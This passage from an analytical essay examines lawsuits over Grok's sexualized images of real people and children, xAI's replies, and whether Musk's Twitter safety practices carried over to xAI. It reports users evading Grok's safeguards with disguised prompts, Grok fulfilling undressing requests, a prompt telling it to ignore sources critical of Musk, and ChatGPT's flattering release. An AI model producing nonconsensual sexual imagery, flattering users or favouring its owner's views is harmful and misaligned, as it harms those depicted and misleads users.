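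Virginia also alleges that xAI, in its published system prompts, told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. A court can check this by reading the prompts. xAI could answer that adults often call other adults girls, and that an overcautious model refuses many harmless requests. That is a reasonable argument for conversation, but when Grok is asked to undress someone in a photograph, mistaking a child for an adult does far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

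Virginia's other main allegation is that X's January announcements about the new limits were false or misleading, because users could still create the images through the app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded ways around the limits. The press tests from January support the claim about the app. Whether X misled anyone depends on the announcements' exact wording, since a promise about the @grok account alone would have been largely accurate.

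xAI's marketing may complicate these cases. The company openly advertised a spicy mode and had promised from the start to answer questions that other chatbots reject, so it can say that nobody expected a prudish product. The states can reply that the marketing told users what they could do to imaginary people, not what strangers could do to them.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, plus any profits from the conduct. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A thousand would cost $2.5 million, and a hundred thousand would cost $250 million. Both state suits draw heavily on press investigations, so the states will need testimony or internal documents to prove what the companies knew.

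New Mexico's suit, filed in Santa Fe on December 1, names Musk personally, and the other defendants include xAI and X. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) also lists SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualized images of adults and children who live in New Mexico, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (Vikram, 2026). That is far fewer than the national estimates, but it would be easier to prove because the state can present specific images of identified people.

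The state also says xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent. It is asking for $5,000 per willful violation, the surrender of profits, and measures to end what it calls a public nuisance.

An executive is not automatically liable for what a company does, so New Mexico will probably have to show that Musk took part in the conduct. His public posts are the easiest evidence to obtain. Testimony that he pushed for longer conversations would show a motive. An order from him to weaken the image safeguards, or a warning that he read and rejected, would be much stronger evidence, but no such document is public.

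Individuals have also sued. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges in a federal suit that Grok posted sexualized images of her, including some without her hijab. A standard based on nudity would miss the harm of showing her without it. Vergnolle also cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, and a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. Proving either accusation would require direct evidence from inside the company.

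### xAI's replies and its own lawsuits

After the Virginia and Oregon suits, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police.

xAI sued one such user on July 14, 2026. It alleges that the man, whom police had arrested in South Carolina on child exploitation charges, opened several accounts and used misleading prompts to get past Grok's safeguards. *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) describes the suit as one of the first of its kind. xAI says he broke its terms of service and is seeking damages, partly for harm to its reputation.

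In the complaint, xAI states that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. If the figures are right, the company was doing substantial enforcement, but they don't show how many illegal images Grok made, because a report can also concern a failed attempt or a picture that a user uploaded.

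People who request such images are responsible for doing so, and a determined offender can get around a good filter. That defense is stronger for a man who allegedly disguised his requests than for the January episode, when large numbers of people made undisguised requests in public and Grok fulfilled them. The offender's guilt also doesn't settle whether xAI should have built the tool differently.

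On July 27, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general to block the country's first state ban on nudification technology, which the legislature had passed almost unanimously. Under the law, a company faces a $500,000 fine each time someone uses its product to make a sexually explicit image of a person without consent. Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*, reported xAI's argument that the law violates the right to free speech and does not define "intimate parts" clearly enough.

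xAI gave an example that President Trump had posted, an AI-made picture of himself and members of his cabinet in swimwear in a Washington reflecting pool. If a man's bare chest counts as an intimate part, the company argued, this harmless joke would be illegal. The point about vagueness has some force, because a company facing $500,000 per image would block a great deal of lawful satire to be safe. A legislature could fix that with a narrower definition, however, and keep the ban.

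xAI said it did not object to outlawing the distribution of fake nudes of real people without their consent, only to a law that went "far beyond that goal." Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that there were worthy debates to have about AI policy and that "this is not one of them." The distinction between making and distributing an image matters for someone who uses the app in private. It would not have helped xAI in January, when the @grok account did both in a single reply.

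## Whether Twitter's practices carried over into xAI

The claim that Twitter's problems carried over into xAI can mean two things. One is that Grok depends on X, which had lost most of its safety engineers and was slow to remove what Grok posted there. The lack of engineers would have been a problem for Grok under any management. The other meaning is that Musk ran both companies the same way and got similar failures, which is a more ambitious claim and harder to prove.

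### The argument about management

The argument has four premises:

1. Musk had the final say at both companies.
2. Both companies had few people who could stop a release or a rule change.
3. Both corrected mistakes after a public outcry more than before release.
4. These features caused the failures.

In its registration document, SpaceX describes X, xAI and itself as "entities under common control" and warns investors that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. This establishes his authority but not which decisions he made himself, and he may have left many to others.

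The evidence that few people could stop a release is mixed. For Twitter, it includes the company's own staffing figures and a named witness, Yoel Roth. Roth said in November 2022 that Twitter had launched its paid verification checkmark against his trust and safety team's advice, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). Spammers soon used the checkmark to impersonate companies such as Eli Lilly and Lockheed Martin. After Roth's successor left in June 2023, X took nine months to name a new head of safety, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

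The documents on xAI are the company's admission that someone got around its prompt review and a series of safety frameworks in which xAI never identifies who can stop a release, though someone may have that power. The accounts of a tiny safety team and ignored warnings come mostly from unnamed former employees, and from Devin Kim, who is suing the company.

Dated public posts show that both companies often corrected mistakes late, but it is easy to give this too much weight, because outsiders rarely hear about faults that a company catches before release. Suppose two companies each prepare 20 faulty changes, and one catches 18 before release while the other catches four. The public sees two failures at the first and 16 at the second, all of them fixed after release. The number of failures is therefore more informative than the number fixed late. Grok has had many failures, but it answers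 in public, so they are easier to count than those of other chatbots.

The causal link between safety staffing and Grok's failures is an inference. It is most convincing for the sexualized images of January 2026, because staff had warned about them and the tool failed on plain requests that any tester could have typed. It is weaker for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, which followed a code update that restored old instructions. A larger team might also have missed that problem.

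### Who makes the link and who rejects it

J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen has made the fullest case that Twitter's practices carried over into xAI. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) starts with Twitter's account reinstatements and reduced use of human moderators, then covers Grok's marketing, its 2024 image tool and Musk's request in February 2025 that users "post your best unhinged NSFW Grok post." Branch concludes that the harms were "neither accidental nor unforeseeable" and that the company's decisions "prioritized speed, engagement, and permissiveness over protection."

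This history is good evidence that xAI could have foreseen the harm, but weaker evidence that Twitter's practices caused it, because the order of events doesn't show how they are connected. Branch was also arguing against the US government's use of Grok, and he described all of the estimated 3 million sexualized images as nonconsensual, although the researchers had not measured consent.

A legal scholar writing in The News Minute was not surprised that X had apparently left requests to remove Grok's images unanswered, because Musk had fired 80 percent of the engineers who worked on trust and safety. This narrower claim is more convincing, because removing images from X was the kind of work those engineers had supported, but it does not explain why Grok made the images.

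Regulators have been more cautious about xAI. Julie Inman Grant, head of the Australian regulator eSafety, previously worked at Twitter, according to the Lowy Institute's *Julie Inman Grant*. In January 2024, she said in remarks published by eSafety that cutting safety staff while readmitting thousands of banned users created "a bit of a perfect storm." She was talking about hate on the platform and did not mention Grok.

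Two years later her agency wrote to X about child sexual exploitation material. In the letter, included in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), the agency reminded the company that Musk had called removing such material "priority #1" in November 2022, and said it had not found the material as readily accessible on any other mainstream service. Much of the letter concerns hashtags that people used to advertise the material, so it is evidence about moderation at X more than about Grok. Inman Grant, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, told Australian senators that her investigations into xAI and into illegal content on X were "related," but did not say that one problem had caused the other. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the platform's problem with sexualized AI images extends far beyond Grok.

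Roth's best-known criticism dates from November 2022, before xAI existed. He said he had resigned partly because Musk was ruling Twitter "by dictatorial edict rather than by policy." That supports the argument's account of Twitter, but Roth could not have been comparing Twitter with xAI.

Musk rejected former employees' claim that safety at xAI was dead, replying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). A month earlier he had called the campaign against the sexualized images an "excuse for censorship," as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). X's first official response came after nearly a week of protests and blamed the users who had typed the requests, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

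Musk has a point about safety departments, because the engineers who build a feature can often prevent a fault more easily than a separate team can find it later. But if safety is everyone's job, someone still has to be able to stop a launch that colleagues want. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has that risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

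### Haste and the pursuit of users

xAI started years after its main rivals. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy judged Grok 3 close to OpenAI's strongest models in reasoning, and found this "quite incredible" for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier, Nolan (2025) reported. A former employee still described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase" a year later, in remarks quoted by Petrova (2026).

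If haste was the main cause, we would expect xAI to have neglected tedious safety work even where neither Musk's opinions nor user numbers were at stake, and to have improved once it caught up with its competitors. Its late and partly inaccurate model cards show that it did neglect such work. There is less evidence that it improved, since Grok 4.7 apparently came out without a public card even though its predecessor had matched an OpenAI model on one benchmark.

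Haste was also partly Musk's choice, so it is hard to treat as an alternative to the argument about his management. In February 2026 he told xAI's staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He divided the company into four areas: the chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a software business run by AI agents. None was a safety division, though safety staff could work within any of them.

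A company that mainly wanted more use of its chatbot would instead quickly fix failures that brought in no users and hesitate over the ones that did. The timing of xAI's corrections fits this fairly well. The South Africa replies and the praise of Hitler ended within a day, but xAI took more than a week to restrict the image editing that had brought record engagement.

Part of the difference may be technical, since deleting a sentence from a prompt is easier than building an image filter. But xAI could have switched off image editing while it built the filter. xAI also made its permissive features deliberately. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, SpaceX's filing describes the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as designed to be less reserved.

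Other AI companies were under similar pressure. David Evan Harris, the former Meta employee, told Siddiqui and colleagues that limits on realistic images of real people were loosening across the industry as companies tried to show growth. But the pursuit of users does not explain the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk or Grok's searches for his opinions, since both did little to keep people chatting.

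### Resistance below Musk

Kim's lawsuit alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba obstructed safety work that Musk expected. If Ba was the main obstacle, xAI's safety work should have improved after he left in February 2026. Internal records should also show Musk asking for tests that nobody ran, but no such records are public.

The model cards issued after Ba left are inconclusive. Grok 4.20, released two months later, carried out more malicious tasks than Grok 4, while the results in the cards from that summer were mostly better. By then SpaceX owned xAI and a California safety law was in force, so any improvement could have had several causes.

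Musk's testimony in the OpenAI case fits Kim's account in one respect. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. An owner who doesn't follow such documents might not notice that a manager had ignored his instructions. He would still be responsible for the lack of supervision, and Ba's conduct at xAI can't explain what Musk did at Twitter before xAI existed.

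### The difficulty of controlling a chatbot

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said of the July 2025 posts that "they turned the dial further than they intended," according to The Irish Times (2025). SpaceX similarly warns investors that it may not be able to find or fix every AI failure before it happens. If the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI was the main problem, careful developers should have comparable failures, the failures should surprise the system's builders, and simple precautions should often not work.

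The July posts fit this well. Even Musk's critics had little reason to expect that an old instruction to match a post's tone would have such results.

The images fit it badly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, pointed out that Grok was already marking some images as not safe for work, so users had to click to see them. xAI could have used the same detector to keep those images off the public feed. The detector made mistakes, but a request to undress someone in a photograph should have removed most of the doubt about the resulting image.

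### Similar failures at Google and OpenAI

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini made historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. About three weeks after launching the tool, Google stopped it from making pictures of people, and began restoring that function in August.

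In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like praise.

Both companies had far more safety staff than xAI, yet users found both faults after release. A large safety team therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will find such faults first, and Musk's companies are not the only ones that correct mistakes after an outcry. Google's failure also resembles the July posts, because Google and xAI each overcorrected for what it saw as a bias in its model, Google about race and xAI about politics.

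Google responded by switching off a whole function for months, and OpenAI went back to its previous model, whereas in January 2026 xAI kept selling access to the image tool. This difference is better evidence about xAI's priorities than the original fault. But the Google and OpenAI cases were chosen because they resemble Grok's failures, so they are not a fair sample. A proper comparison would count serious failures per release at each company and account for how many of them outsiders could see.

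Some former OpenAI staff have also criticized the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its preparations for very capable AI, left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the court also heard that pressure to market products had compromised the company's commitment to safety. Tech Policy Press reports that other social media companies soon followed Musk in cutting trust and safety staff. Such cuts alone therefore can't explain what was unusual about Grok.

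### Dismantling a safety organization and never building one

Twitter lost most of its safety engineers under Musk, while xAI never had a safety engineering group of comparable size. This is the biggest difference between the two companies, and it weakens the comparison.

Researchers could compare Twitter before and after the cuts, but there was no earlier, well-staffed xAI to compare with the later one. Twitter's cuts are also clearer evidence of intent than a tiny safety team at xAI would be. Someone has to decide to cut an existing team, but a young company can end up with a tiny one because every manager hires for something else first. Twitter could have remedied its cuts by rehiring people who knew its tools, while xAI had to work out which safety jobs it needed.

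X's later history makes the two companies look more alike. In 2023, X began planning an in-house moderation team of 500 people, a former safety employee told Fortune (2024). It later announced only 100, and Fortune could not tell whether it had hired more than about a dozen. So under Musk, X also failed to build a safety organization that its own staff had planned. And xAI managers removed one existing precaution in 2025, when they stopped advising workers to skip sexual material.

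### Where xAI departed from Twitter's example

Under Musk, Twitter disbanded its outside safety panel and did not replace it. xAI engaged more with outsiders, at least on paper. It published its system prompts and several safety frameworks, signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and gave outside testers access to some models. California law now requires some of this, but xAI published its first framework and its prompts before that law applied.

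The prompts are the weakest example of a change, because xAI stopped updating them.

xAI did not treat every safety issue as Twitter had treated moderation. In 2025 it loosened its practice on sexual images but added filters for questions about weapons. Musk's views are divided in a similar way. He tends to see limits on speech and sexual content as censorship, but he has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic.

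### What one owner and two companies can support

Two companies are a very small sample, and these two are not independent. They have had the same owner throughout, share a platform, and have belonged to the same group since March 2025. Neither gave its safety staff real authority, so this sample offers no comparison with a Musk company that did.

Counting Grok's failures separately does not solve this. *No Grok No*, a commentary on the July 2025 posts, concluded that ["Three (escalating) times is enemy action."]

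*No Grok No* is right that each repeated failure makes a one-off accident a less likely explanation. But a shortage of staff, a user-engagement target and an owner's habits would all produce repeated failures, so the repetition doesn't show which was responsible.

Musk's other companies could provide more cases. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency, according to Claims Journal. SpaceX has defended its safety record. The injuries seem to fit the same pattern, but almost any owner would look bad if judged only by companies chosen for their well-known problems. A fair test would compare all of Musk's companies with similar firms. Injuries in a rocket factory may also have little bearing on how a chatbot behaves.

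xAI has also changed a great deal since 2025. Musk wrote in March 2026 that it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up," according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Evidence about a staff that has largely left is a poor guide to what their replacements will do.

Even well-informed people have misjudged Musk's companies. In a New York Times essay soon after he resigned, Roth argued that Apple and Google had "enormous power to shape the decisions Twitter makes," because they could remove it from their app stores. In *Q&A with Yoel Roth, Twitter’s former head of trust and safety*, he later admitted that one of the essay's forecasts had been wrong. In January 2026, US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok over the sexualized images. By early February, Grok was among the ten most popular free apps in Apple's store.

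The record suggests that outsiders should not rely on xAI to stop a new Grok feature before release when the feature is likely to increase use, Musk is promoting it, and the objections concern speech or sexual content. The record is a much weaker basis for predicting how xAI would handle a model that failed a weapons test. A documented case of a safety manager delaying a launch that Musk wanted would be a good reason to revise the prediction about new features.
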